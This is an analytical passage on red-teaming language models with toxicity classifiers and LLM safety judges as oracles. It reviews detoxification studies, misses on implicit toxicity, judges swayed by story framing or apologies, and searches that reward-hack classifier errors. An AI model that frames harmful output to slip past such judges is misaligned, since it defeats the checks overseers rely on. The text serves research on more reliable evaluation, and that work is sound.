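A red-teaming search is meant to raise a toxicity score, while detoxifying a language model is meant to lower one, often using the same classifiers. Detoxification experiments are useful here because people have rated the models' output before and after optimisation, and their ratings show which of the classifier's errors remain afterwards.

### Detoxifying a model with a classifier

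Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, worked with a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on C4, a large collection of web text. They tried three interventions, separately and together:

- **Training filter.** They removed every training document that Perspective scored above a threshold, then trained a new model on the rest. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22% of the documents.
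- **Output filter.** The model wrote up to four continuations of a prompt. The filter returned the first that scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none did. A separate BERT classifier gave these scores, so that Perspective would not be both filter and examiner.
- **PPLM** (Plug and Play Language Models). This method adjusts the model's internal activations as it writes, to steer it away from text that a small toxicity classifier recognises.

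The test set was *RealToxicityPrompts*. It draws on 100,000 sentences from web pages linked on Reddit, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scoring range, and uses the first half of each sentence as a prompt. The model under test continues every prompt 25 times, for up to 20 tokens (words or word fragments), and Perspective scores each continuation. One metric is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all prompts. The other, the probability of toxicity, is the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring above 0.5.

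Perspective was somewhat less reliable on machine-written text even before anyone optimised against it. The benchmark's creators agreed with Perspective 88% of the time on 100 web documents, but 80% of the time on 100 texts by GPT-2.

The table gives the probability of toxicity for four of the models that Welbl and colleagues tested. The last column is the rank correlation between Perspective's scores and human ratings, which they measured on a separate sample of longer continuations.

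| Model | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Training filter at 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Training filter and output filter | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Both filters and PPLM | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.49 |

Welbl and colleagues report a sixfold improvement for toxic prompts and a seventeenfold improvement for non-toxic ones over GPT-2 with PPLM, the strongest earlier result. These ratios may overstate the improvement, because they took the GPT-2 figures from the 2020 paper and Jigsaw retrains Perspective from time to time. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) rescored all the models in HELM, a widely used benchmark, with a newer version of Perspective and found that their toxicity ranking changed. Welbl and colleagues' comparison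 with their own untreated model is more reliable.

In the human study, at least three people rated each of 300 continuations per model. High scores had become rare, so the researchers included extra high-scoring continuations and corrected for this in the averages. Average human ratings of toxicity fell along with the Perspective scores, so the interventions did make the model less toxic. The order of the models was roughly the same on both measures.

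Perspective was unreliable mainly at high scores. Among continuations it scored above 0.75, people found far fewer toxic ones than the scores implied, and the gap grew as the interventions got stronger. After strong detoxification, most continuations that Perspective rated as likely toxic were false positives.

### Why agreement gets worse

Suppose a classifier flags 100 of a model's continuations and readers find 80 of them toxic, so its precision is 80%. Detoxification then removes 95% of the toxic ones but only half of the 20 harmless ones. The classifier now flags 4 toxic continuations and 10 harmless ones, so its precision is 29%. Precision falls because detoxification removes a larger share of the toxic text than of the harmless text that the classifier wrongly flags.

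Among continuations that scored above 0.5, the words "gay" and "muslim" were more common after the strictest training filter than in the untreated model. The share containing "gay" rose from 4.1% to 30.2%, and the share containing "muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. A model can probably avoid insults more easily than it can continue a sentence about gay people without naming them. As a rough check, one of the researchers read 50 random continuations and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and 34% unclear.

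The correlations in the table are harder to interpret. They fell from 0.49 to 0.17 as Welbl and colleagues added the two filters, but rose back to 0.49 when they added PPLM. PPLM alone also gave a higher correlation (0.59) than no intervention, so lowering the scores doesn't always reduce agreement. The final 0.49 is weak evidence about high scores, since only three continuations in that sample scored 0.75 or more. Correlations also tend to shrink when texts vary less in toxicity, even if the classifier judges each one as well as before.

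The figures for the highest-scoring texts are the most relevant to a search. When continuations of toxic prompts scored above 0.75, the correlation between score and human rating was 0.65 for the untreated model and 0.13 for the model trained with the strictest filter. Ranking the filtered model's output by score would show very little about which of the top texts people would object to.

Low scores also hid harm. With the strictest training filter, the model predicted web text about as well as an untreated model less than a third of its size. It lost more accuracy on text about women than about men, more on text about minority ethnic groups than about European Americans, and more on tweets in African American English than on those in White-aligned English. The model had become worse at writing about these groups in any tone, including a friendly one.

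The classifier's scores also showed a difference between dialects that human ratings did not. After filtering, prompts in African American English had a probability of toxicity of 0.22, compared with 0.14 for White-aligned English. Human ratings averaged 0.02 and 0.04 respectively, with standard errors of 0.03 and 0.04, so they showed no real difference.

### Two forums and a generic classifier

Testers also use toxicity scores to rank models. In *Measuring Misogyny in Natural Language Generation*, Snoswell, Nelson and colleagues (2023) built a case in which they thought they knew the right ranking beforehand. They fine-tuned one copy of Pythia, an open model with 12 billion parameters, on posts from r/Incels, a forum that Reddit banned in 2017, and another on posts from r/ForeverAlone. People in both forums wrote about loneliness and failed relationships, but earlier qualitative research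 had found markedly more misogyny in r/Incels.

The researchers gave the models the prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and scored 25 completions of each. They used Detoxify, an open-source classifier, because their free access to Perspective allowed only one query per second. The two classifiers' toxicity scores correlated at 0.86 on the benchmark's own texts. For comparison, the researchers also counted completions that contained a word from an expert-compiled lexicon of misogynistic language.

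| Model | Highest of 25 scores, averaged over prompts | Completions scoring above 0.5 | Completions with a lexicon word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia without fine-tuning | 0.49 | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| Fine-tuned on r/ForeverAlone | 0.77 | 9.1% | 5.5% |
| Fine-tuned on r/Incels | 0.35 | 12.0% | 9.4% |

The r/Incels model was the least toxic of the three by average highest score, but the most toxic by the share of completions scoring above 0.5. By the first measure, fine-tuning on a notoriously misogynistic forum had made the model less toxic. (Another table in the paper gives its average highest score as 0.32, which doesn't affect the ranking.)

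Both results can be right if the high scores cluster on certain prompts. If the 12% of completions that scored above 0.5 were spread evenly, about 96% of prompts would have at least one among their 25 completions, and the average highest score would be close to 0.5 or higher. It was 0.35, so at least 30% of the prompts had no completion above 0.5. A tester who reported only the average highest score, a standard metric for this benchmark, would have missed the cluster and recommended the wrong model.

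The lexicon gave the expected ranking, but its compilers designed it to study misogyny in communities like these, so it probably includes much of the jargon that the r/Incels model had learned. The expected ranking came from research on the forums, and nobody had yet systematically read what the models wrote. Snoswell and colleagues call their results preliminary, but the results show that two summaries of the same classifier's scores can rank the same models in opposite orders, and that neither summary measures misogyny.

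### Toxic replies without abusive words

In *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Wen, Ke and colleagues (2023) studied implicit toxicity, meaning replies that are toxic in what they imply but contain no openly abusive words. Three human annotators labelled each reply, and the researchers then ran five classifiers on the GPT-3.5 replies that the annotators had found toxic.

| Classifier | Toxic replies missed |
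|---|---|
| Perspective API | 96.69% |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 96.69% |
| RoBERTa trained on ToxiGen | 75.14% |
| RoBERTa trained on hostile conversations with chatbots | 64.09% |
| Davinci003, a general language model prompted as a judge | 58.47% |

The researchers had asked for text of this kind, so these aren't miss rates for ordinary chatbot output. The same five classifiers missed between 25% and 82% of the toxic replies in an older collection, in which crowdworkers provoked chatbots. Perspective and OpenAI's endpoint did poorly on both sets, which fits their record on implied hate in human writing. (OpenAI has since replaced the model behind its endpoint.) Wen and colleagues also found that further training can make a model produce more toxic replies that classifiers miss.

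One of their control experiments in effect tested detoxification. They used reinforcement learning to reward a model for low scores from a single toxicity classifier, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Annotators found 54.0% of the starting model's replies toxic, compared with 20.9% of the trained model's. But the five classifiers missed, on average, 76.7% of the starting model's toxic replies and 86.3% of the trained model's.

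We can multiply these figures to estimate what a tester without human readers would have seen. Toxic replies that an average classifier caught fell from 12.6% of all replies to 2.9%, a drop of 77%. Those it missed fell from 41.4% to 18.0%, a drop of 56%. Toxic replies as a whole fell by 61%, so the scores exaggerated a large improvement. After training, the average classifier missed about six toxic replies for each one it caught, up from about three before.

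Optimisation removes the toxic text that a classifier recognises faster than it removes the rest. As a result, a larger share of the remaining toxic text has a low score. False positives also make up a larger share of the remaining high scores, as Welbl and colleagues found.

At least some of these misses can be fixed. Wen and colleagues added 4,000 human-labelled toxic replies to the training data for a new classifier, which then caught 82% of GPT-3.5's implicitly toxic replies, compared with 42% for the best of the three existing classifiers they tested. The new classifier had an easier task, though, because half of its added examples also came from GPT-3.5.

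### Current judges and the style of a response

A guard model or a large language model acting as a judge should depend less on single words. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested whether the style of a response affects four open safety judges: the guard models ShieldGemma, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, and the fine-tuned Llama 2 classifier from HarmBench, a red-teaming benchmark. They used 100 responses from an existing dataset, half of which were harmful according to the majority of three human labels.

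A language model then rewrote every response as a bulleted list, as a news report and as a story, keeping the meaning unchanged. Annotators labeled the rewrites without seeing the original labels, and the two sets of labels matched in 99% to 100% of cases. The story versions had the largest effect.

| Judge | Harmful responses missed: original | Harmful responses missed: as a story | Harmless responses flagged: original | Harmless responses flagged: as a story |
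|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

With the story style, misses rose and false positives fell for three of the judges. The style seems to have made them more lenient towards harmful and harmless responses alike, and Llama Guard 3 slightly stricter. The samples are small, so a single response accounts for 2 points in the table. The HarmBench classifier went from 6 misses to 18, which is unlikely to be chance, but WildGuard missed only five more responses. The news style doubled the HarmBench classifier's misses to 24% and barely affected the other judges. The bulleted lists made little difference to any judge.

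These changes had no intent to deceive behind them. Under deliberate manipulation of the responses, some judges classified every harmful one as safe.

**Apologies.** Models often begin a refusal with an apology, so a judge can treat apologetic wording as a sign of safety. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) asked 11 language models which of two responses was safer. In one test the two were identical except for an added apology, so the correct answer was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo nearly always preferred the apologetic version, and the largest bias the paper reports is 98%.

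That figure overstates the practical problem, because the judges had no other basis for choosing. When the researchers compared responses from two different models and added apologies to one side, the win rate changed by at most 15 points. One judge, Command R, tended to prefer responses without apologies in both tests, and the larger Command R Plus was almost unaffected.

Judges that agreed more with human raters weren't reliably more robust. This makes sense if most of the safe responses in a test set contain an apology, since a judge can then score well by recognising apologies. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also tried juries, which decide by majority vote. The best had three members, chosen partly so that their biases would cancel out. It was more robust than the individual judges, but apologies and the order of the two responses still affected its verdicts.

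Red-teaming oracles usually score one response at a time, so results from paired comparisons don't transfer directly. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested single verdicts by adding text that changed only a response's tone or framing, leaving the original response intact, and comparing the verdicts of eight judges. Most judges' verdicts barely changed, but a few judges had specific weaknesses. Tone changes alone flipped about 2% of correct verdicts on two of the judges and 0.6% or less on the other language-model judges. On one judge, a stricter grading prompt reduced the largest effect about tenfold.

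The newer results are fairly reassuring about judges as a group, but a tester relies on one judge. Results from another judge, or even from the same model with a different grading prompt, are weak evidence of how often the tester's judge will miss harm.

Using several judges helps only when their misses differ, because a majority vote can't catch a harmful response that every judge misses. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, audited seven judges on Chinese-language responses, and none had both the best recall and the lowest false positive rate. Some forms of response reduced recall for all seven.

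**Subject matter.** *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that language-model judges are generally poor at recognising unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at recognising explicit harm such as violence. A tester may not be able to fix this by writing the neglected kind of harm into the judge's instructions. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges and found that they could learn from new information in the prompt, but were unlikely to change their verdicts when the context or the definition of safety differed from their prior assumptions.

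### What a search does with a miss

In a fixed test, a missed response lowers the measured rate of harm and has no further effect. In a search, it also changes which prompts come next. Take two families of prompts that draw equally harmful responses. One family draws openly abusive text, which the oracle flags 90% of the time. The other draws veiled abuse, which it flags 30% of the time. If each round copies prompts in proportion to how often the oracle flags their responses, the ratio between the families after k rounds is

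$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.3}\right)^{k} = 3^{k}$$

The two families begin in equal numbers. After five rounds, prompts from the first family outnumber those from the second 243 to 1, and the second makes up 0.4% of the total. The search has almost stopped testing for a type of harm that the target model produces every time.

People who review the search's hits will notice false positives, because those are in the report. They won't see the misses unless someone also reads low-scoring responses. Suppose the developer uses the report to train the target not to produce open abuse, then repeats the search with the same classifier and finds very little. The model will look much safer in the new report, but veiled abuse may be as common as before.

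With a fixed sample of prompts, a tester can correct for misses. The share of responses that the oracle flags, p, is the denominator of the earlier precision formula, πt + (1 − π)f. Solving for π, the true share of harmful responses, gives

$$\pi = \frac{p - f}{t - f}$$

If the oracle flags 4% of responses, catches 60% of harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, about 5% of responses are harmful. The least reliable figure in this estimate is t, the share of harmful responses that the oracle catches, because the tester has usually measured it on someone else's data. If the developer has trained the target against a similar classifier, t may be much lower, as it was in Wen and colleagues' control experiment. If t is 20% and the other figures stay the same, about 16% of responses are harmful.

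The correction fails after a search because the search keeps prompts whose responses the oracle catches and discards those that would have shown a low t. The surviving prompts therefore have a high t and appear to need little correction.

A style-sensitive classifier also makes comparisons between models unfair. A model that swears will give a search plenty of reward, while an equally harmful model that is polite, hedged or apologetic may give it hardly any. Safety training tends to make models more polite, hedged or apologetic, so the search could overstate how much a model has improved.

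Sampling a prompt repeatedly makes the oracle less likely to miss all of its harmful responses. If the oracle catches 30% of them and the misses are independent, there is a 97% chance that it flags at least one of ten harmful responses, which may be enough to keep the prompt in the search. With Perspective's 3.3% catch rate on implicit toxicity, the chance is only 29%. The real chances are probably lower, because misses, like false positives, tend to recur on the same prompt.

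## Reinforcement learning that exploited its classifier

Red teaming by reinforcement learning largely goes back to Perez and colleagues. They first fine-tuned their generator on questions that had drawn flagged replies, then trained it to raise the classifier's score further. To stop it from settling on one high-scoring question, they added a KL divergence penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model, with weight α on the penalty and 1 − α on the reward objective.

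| Source of the questions | Replies flagged as offensive | Three-word sequences that are distinct |
|---|---|---|
| Generator without training | 3.7% | 70.5% |
| Generator after fine-tuning | 8.7% | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 23.3% |
| People paid to provoke chatbots | 11.7% | 69.1% |

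Lowering α from 0.4 to 0.3 tripled the share of flagged replies, but the questions became much more alike. At 0.3, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?"

This may be a real fault in the chatbot. When asked in ordinary questions to pick a superpower, it sometimes chose invisibility to spy on people, which Perez and colleagues count as a morally questionable desire. The classifier flagged 46.3% of the replies that mentioned "invisibility". But a wish to spy isn't rude or disrespectful, so readers who apply Perspective's definition of toxicity might not object. The 42.3% in the table comes from the same classifier that supplied the reward, which was right 84.5% of the time on a standard set of provocative conversations.

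Such doubts are more serious when the prompts are repetitive. If readers judged the replies about invisibility harmless, most of the hits at α = 0.3 could no longer count, whereas a varied set of prompts would lose only a few hits.

### New prompts, polite replies

*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* addressed the repetition by adding an entropy bonus and a novelty reward to the generator's reward. The entropy bonus makes the generator's choices more random. The novelty reward is higher for prompts that share few word sequences with earlier prompts and differ from them in meaning. A stronger KL penalty also made the prompts more varied, but they drew fewer toxic responses. The novelty reward avoided this trade-off in the paper's tests.

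Novelty rewards do not check whether the classifier's scores are correct, though. Once a generator has found one of the classifier's errors, a novelty reward encourages it to find others.

The method's hardest target was Llama-2-7b-chat, a model with extensive safety training. The oracle for this test was a RoBERTa classifier trained on the implicit hate in ToxiGen. Meta had reported that this classifier scored none of the model's responses to ToxiGen's own prompts as toxic. The search found 196 prompts whose responses the classifier scored as toxic, and the researchers present them as successes.

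The four examples in the main text look like false positives. When asked for the most important thing a child can do for a parent, Llama 2 thanked the user and replied that the question was "not factually coherent" because a child can't do anything for a parent. The classifier gave this reply a toxicity probability of 85%. Another reply, which scored 51%, declined to describe playing college football, claiming that it isn't a real activity. The highest-scoring reply, at 94%, told the user that a language model can't become a doctor.

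These replies are wrong or silly, and the one about children is a little insulting, but few readers would call them toxic. They probably result from an instruction in Llama 2's system prompt: if a question made no sense or was not factually coherent, the model should explain why instead of answering. The search seems to have found questions that make the model apply this instruction when it shouldn't. The replies are denials that somebody can do something, and they may resemble the implied put-downs in ToxiGen closely enough to raise the score.

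False positives alone could also easily account for the number of hits. The other instruction-following runs in the paper generated about 40,000 prompts each. If this one did too, 196 hits are about 0.5% of the total. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless replies would have produced about 400 hits.

For comparison, 16 people spent five minutes each trying to provoke the same model. None of their 100 prompts drew a response that scored above 0.5. The researchers take this as evidence for the strength of automated search, but all 100 would fail about 61% of the time ($0.995^{100}$) even if each had the same 0.5% chance of a hit as the search's prompts. The participants were also looking for toxic responses, so they had little reason to ask polite questions about parents or football.

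### Weighing toxicity against natural wording

Lee and colleagues also wanted varied prompts, but they changed how the generator learns. They trained it as a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which aims to produce each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. An ordinary reinforcement-learning method tends to concentrate on whichever prompt has the highest reward. Their reward for a prompt x is

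$$R(x) = \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\log p_\psi(c = 1 \mid x, y)\big]\Big)\cdot p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)^{1/\gamma}$$

The first factor rewards toxicity. It takes the logarithm of the classifier's score for each response y, averages the results and divides by β. The second factor is the probability of the prompt under a reference language model, which is higher for natural wording. The constants β and γ set the weights of the first and second factors respectively, and a smaller constant gives its factor more weight.

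Averaging logarithms favours prompts whose responses all score high. Lee and colleagues estimated the average from five responses per prompt. If four score 0.99 and the fifth scores 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.79, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 0.39. They set β to 0.1, which makes the toxicity factor the tenth power of that figure, so this prompt would appear about 10,000 times less often than an equally natural one whose responses all score 0.99.

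This helps when the classifier happens to misjudge one response in five, but not when it makes the same error on every response to a prompt, such as misreading a refusal that the target repeats almost word for word.

The smaller β is, the more unnatural the generator's prompts can be if they score higher. With β at 0.1, doubling the score from 0.5 to 1 multiplies the reward by $2^{10}$, or about 1,000. The generator will therefore produce a prompt that scores 1 as often as one that scores 0.5, even if the first is about a thousand times less probable under the reference model. With β at 0.01, the factor is $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$.

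In one of the paper's examples, two prompts with nearly perfect toxicity scores have log-probabilities of about −83 and −26 under the reference model, so with γ at 1, the second is about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the first. The toxicity factor is far too small to offset that difference when β is 0.1, but doubling the score would outweigh it when β is 0.01.

So when β is too small, the generator will use almost any wording, however strange, that the classifier scores slightly higher. The "spurious modes" that Lee and colleagues warn about are groups of prompts that score high only because of the classifier's mistakes. *ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem, in which searches for toxicity alone often end in unintelligible prompts that are unlikely to arise in practice. Hardy, Liu and colleagues train their generator to prefer likely prompts.

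GFlowNet training doesn't make the reward itself any more accurate. With γ at 1, a perfectly trained GFlowNet would sample prompts from

$$p^*(x) \propto p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\, e^{f(x)/\beta}$$

where f(x) is the average log score. The same distribution maximises the KL-penalised objective from the first section if f is the reward and λ equals β. The two methods differ in how well they reach this distribution without collapsing onto a few prompts. Both will sample a natural-sounding false positive as readily as an equally natural prompt that draws real harm.

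The reference model is also a rough measure of naturalness. It multiplies one probability per token, so it penalises long prompts as well as strange ones. It also appears to be the generator's starting point, a copy of GPT-2 that the researchers had already fine-tuned on 3,003 toxic prompts, so a direct request for something violent may count as quite natural.

### Refusals that scored as hate speech

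In an appendix, Lee and colleagues replaced Llama Guard, their usual reward for safety-trained targets, with a RoBERTa hate-speech classifier. They trained a new generator against Llama-2-7b-chat, then scored the generator's results with Llama Guard.

The paper gives four examples, and Llama 2 refuses in all of them. Three of the prompts ask for ways to hurt members of a group with an invented name, and the fourth asks for a video about Nazis. Each time, the model replies that it can't fulfil the request and says what it won't do and to whom. The RoBERTa classifier scored these exchanges between 0.72 and 0.96, while Llama Guard scored them between 0.00 and 0.02.

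The RoBERTa classifier may have reacted to the group and the violence named in a refusal, much as the classifiers tested with HateCheck reacted to quoted hate speech.

The prompt may also contribute to the error, since Lee and colleagues say the classifier takes the prompt and response together as input. The four examples aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations, but scoring each refusal again with a harmless prompt would help.

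All four prompts are short and grammatical, and the reward included the reference-likelihood term. Penalties for unnatural wording can keep a search from exploiting the classifier's errors on strange text, but they help little when the classifier also makes errors on plain English.

The method's second stage can spread such errors. It collects first-stage prompts that have a toxicity score above 0.7 and sufficiently natural wording, then retrains the generator to imitate them all equally. All four examples have scores that would pass this filter.

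Lee and colleagues report in an appendix that the curiosity-driven method and REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement-learning algorithm with no reward for variety, also exploited the RoBERTa classifier, on both Gemma-2b-it and Llama-2-7b-chat. The failure therefore isn't limited to GFlowNets. But Lee and colleagues don't report what share of any method's hits were false, so the appendix doesn't show how common the reward hacking was.

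The evidence for these four false positives is good, even though the only formal check was another classifier, because any reader can see that the responses are refusals. The evidence that Llama Guard solved the problem is weaker.

### Llama Guard as the reward

With Llama Guard as the reward, the two-stage GFlowNet method produced prompts for Gemma-2b-it whose responses Llama Guard flagged 85% of the time. REINFORCE reached 98%, but its prompts were almost identical to one another. The curiosity-driven method, the baseline mentioned in the first section, found nothing on either Gemma-2b-it or Llama-2-7b-chat.

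The method failed on Llama-2-7b-chat in Lee and colleagues' test, whereas *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming* reported 196 successes on the same model with its ToxiGen classifier. The results aren't directly comparable, because Lee and colleagues ran their own version of the method and started it from a different generator. But we would expect this difference if the earlier successes were mostly classifier errors that Llama Guard doesn't share.

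A further result suggests that Llama Guard was responding to the target's answers and not merely to violent or illegal-sounding prompts. When the researchers fine-tuned Gemma-2b-it to refuse the prompts that the two-stage method had found, the share of flagged exchanges for that method's prompts fell from 85% to about 4%. If Llama Guard had been flagging the prompts alone, teaching the model to refuse would have made little difference.

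Second, they tried the REINFORCE prompts on ten other models. Llama Guard flagged 91% of the exchanges with one, a Mistral model, and none of those with the other nine. If the prompts alone could fool Llama Guard, it should have flagged exchanges with all ten.

These results make it unlikely that refusals account for many of the hits, but they don't rule out false positives among responses that comply. Some of the printed examples look plainly harmful, such as a reply from Gemma with steps for falsifying financial records (0.97). Others are hard to take seriously as harmful. Llama Guard gave 0.89 to a tutorial on making and selling canisters of "alcohol oil" at an airport, and 0.98 to an invented news story in which Donald Trump builds a skyscraper in the Grand Canyon.

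The news story might not be a false positive if the policy prohibits disinformation. Flagging the canisters is harder to justify. A generator that strings together words about drugs, fakes and secrecy may get a compliant but meaningless answer, and Llama Guard may score that answer by its vocabulary.

The new reward also changed what the generator asked for. With the RoBERTa classifier, it mostly asked for hateful statements and violence against groups, while the prompts printed for Llama Guard are mainly about drugs, fraud, theft and hacking. A developer who switched classifiers to avoid false positives would get fewer of them, but would be testing for different harms and might learn little about hate speech.

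Lee and colleagues also found that many prompts transfer between models. Prompts that the two-stage method found for Llama-2-7b-chat succeeded 65% of the time on GPT-4o. Transfer is good evidence that the method doesn't depend on quirks of one target, but weaker evidence that the answers are harmful, because if a classifier misjudges a certain kind of answer, it will make the same mistake with every model that gives that kind of answer.

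### How much a second classifier can confirm

We can use the example from the first section to estimate how much a second classifier helps. In that example, the classifier flagged 109 responses, but only 9 were harmful. Suppose a second classifier also catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If its errors are independent of the first classifier's, it will flag about 8 of the 9 harmful responses and 1 of the 100 harmless ones. About 89% of the responses that both classifiers flag are then harmful.

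If the second classifier shares half of the first one's mistakes, it still confirms 8 real hits but also 50 false ones, so only 14% of the confirmed hits are real. Its overall accuracy may be the same in both cases. The difference comes from how often it errs on the texts that the first one got wrong, which a tester can learn only by having people read some of those texts.

Disagreement between classifiers is more informative. When one gives a refusal a score of 0.96 and the other gives it 0.02, at least one must be wrong, and reading the text usually shows which. The appendix by Lee and colleagues was useful because that search had not used Llama Guard. Once they used Llama Guard both as the reward and to report the results, they no longer had an independent check.

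### Classifiers built for the target

Would a classifier trained on the target model's own outputs be harder to exploit? Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, compared one with a classifier trained on an existing dataset. Their method has three steps:

1. **Explore.** They sample many outputs from the target, group similar ones into clusters and draw equally from each cluster to get a varied set.
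2. **Establish.** People label the outputs, and the researchers train five RoBERTa-based classifiers on the labels to use together as the oracle.
3. **Exploit.** They train a generator by reinforcement learning to find prompts whose completions the oracle scores as bad. The reward includes a bonus for variety within each batch of prompts.

The first experiment searched for prompts that made GPT-2-xl produce toxic text, with an existing toxicity classifier in place of human labellers. The existing classifier rated under 1% of the model's ordinary outputs as toxic, compared with 31% of the completions after the search. The search's reward came from new classifiers trained on the existing classifier's labels, so a good part of the gain carried over to the existing classifier. Without the variety bonus, the prompts collapsed into strings of "would" and "you", and the existing classifier rated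 none of the completions as toxic.

The main experiment looked for false statements from GPT-3. Contractors labelled 20,000 of the model's statements as something a typical adult would know to be true, something a typical adult would know to be false, or neither. "Neither" covered opinions, vague claims, obscure facts and incomplete sentences. Two people labelled each statement and agreed 60.5% of the time. Of the statements, 60% counted as true, 22% as false and 18% as neither.

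Casper and colleagues compared this oracle with two others. They trained one on CREAK, an existing dataset of about 11,500 claims labelled true or false, and the other on the same 20,000 GPT-3 statements, labelled by ChatGPT instead of people. Then they ran the search against each of the three.

| Training data for the oracle | Ordinary outputs classified as false | Completions classified as false after the search | What the search mostly drew from GPT-3 |
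|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's statements, human labels | 30% | 74% | Text about American politics |
| GPT-3's statements, ChatGPT labels | 17% | 76% | Toxic text and strings of code-like words |
| CREAK | 61% | 95% | Toxic and violent text |

Casper and colleagues found that the completions from the searches with the CREAK and ChatGPT-label oracles had no apparent tendency to be untrue, although every search succeeded by its own scores. Most of these completions made no claim that could be true or false. In one harmless example from the ChatGPT-label run, the prompt was a jumble of words about a routine programming task, shortening a string if it is null. The completion was also a jumble, but the oracle classified it as something commonly known to be false.

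The search could exploit the CREAK oracle because the oracle was trained only on well-formed claims and had only two labels, "true" and "false". When given text that made no claim, it still had to divide its probability between them. The search only had to find the kinds of nonsense that the oracle happened to label "false".

Before that search began, the CREAK oracle had classified 61% of GPT-3's ordinary statements as false, although people found only 22% of them false. On CREAK's own claims, it had correctly classified 78% of the true ones and 75% of the false ones. A tester who looked only at those accuracy figures would have missed the problem, but would probably have caught it by having people label a few hundred of the target's outputs.

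The ChatGPT-label oracle is more worrying because the same check would have found little wrong with it. It classified 17% of ordinary statements as false, close to the human figure. It had also learned from the target's own outputs and had a "neither" option. Yet the share it classified as false rose by 59 percentage points during the search, the largest rise of the three.

The totals did not show how often individual labels were wrong. ChatGPT's labels matched the human ones for 54% of the statements, and people agreed with fewer than half of its "false" labels. An oracle can therefore flag about the right number of texts but often flag the wrong ones. Comparing individual labels with human ones would have revealed this before the search began.

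Casper and colleagues conclude that human labels and data from the target both matter, and that the "neither" label made their oracle harder to exploit. The comparison with ChatGPT is good evidence that human labels matter, because only the source of the labels changed. In the comparison with CREAK, the text, the number of labels and the size of the dataset changed at once, so it's unclear which of them made the difference.

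It's also unclear how much better the human-label search was. The researchers judged the completions by reading them and comparing oracles, but didn't send the completions back to the contractors. They suggest that their oracle had learned to recognise political falsehoods, even though its training data contained almost no political statements. Among the statements labelled false, none mentioned Republicans and one mentioned Democrats.

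The ten randomly chosen examples from that search are mostly broken fragments about Republicans, Democrats and Russians. They look more like misinformation than the programming jumble does, but hardly any make a complete claim. The contractors had to label ungrammatical text as "neither", but the oracle had correctly classified only 19% of the "neither" statements in its validation data. Many of the completions behind the 74% figure may therefore be false positives too.

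## Evolutionary search with a commercial moderation service as oracle

EvoTox runs an evolutionary search with Perspective as the oracle. Unlike Casper and colleagues, its developers then had people (30 psychologists and psychotherapists) rate what the target models had written.

### How EvoTox searches

EvoTox is about as simple as an evolutionary search can be, because it keeps only one prompt at a time. It starts from a question in HarmfulQA, a public set of about 1,900 questions that could draw harmful answers, and repeats four steps:

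1. The prompt generator rephrases the current question five times. Each rephrasing aims at a different kind of answer: homophobic, insulting, racist, sexist or generally toxic.
2. The target model answers each version in a separate chat.
3. Perspective gives every answer six scores, and EvoTox reduces them to one.
4. The highest-scoring version replaces the current question if it scores at least as high. Otherwise the current question stays.

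The search stops after ten rounds, or 50 tests. By then the average score was improving by less than 0.01.

Corbo and colleagues used the maximum of the six scores in these runs because they found that it performed better than the average, but they don't describe the comparison. The maximum is never below the average, so a higher score alone wouldn't show that using the maximum leads to more toxic responses.

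The targets were four models with safety training, which ranged from Mistral 7B to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion parameters. Every version of EvoTox reached higher Perspective scores than random questions from HarmfulQA, prompts from two datasets of harmful requests, and published jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The effect size was always above 0.9, which means that a random EvoTox result scores higher than a random result from another method more than 90% of the time (counting ties as half).

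These comparisons depend on what Perspective measures. AutoDAN, an automated jailbreak method, drew the fewest refusals, but the responses it got scored much lower on Perspective than EvoTox's. Polite instructions for a serious crime could easily score near zero. EvoTox is therefore better at drawing abusive language, but not necessarily at drawing harmful responses in general.

### What the human raters found

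For the human study, the researchers drew 30 evolved prompts at random from the last rounds of their searches and traced each one back to its starting question. They split the target models' 60 responses to these prompts and questions between two surveys. Each survey contained 15 responses to evolved prompts and 15 to starting questions, in random order, and went to 15 of the raters. The raters, who had between 2 and 25 years of professional experience, scored each response from 1 ("not toxic") to 5 ("extremely toxic").

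Responses averaged 1.6 for the starting questions and 4.5 for the evolved prompts. Agreement among the raters was moderate, with a kappa of 0.42 in one survey and 0.43 in the other.

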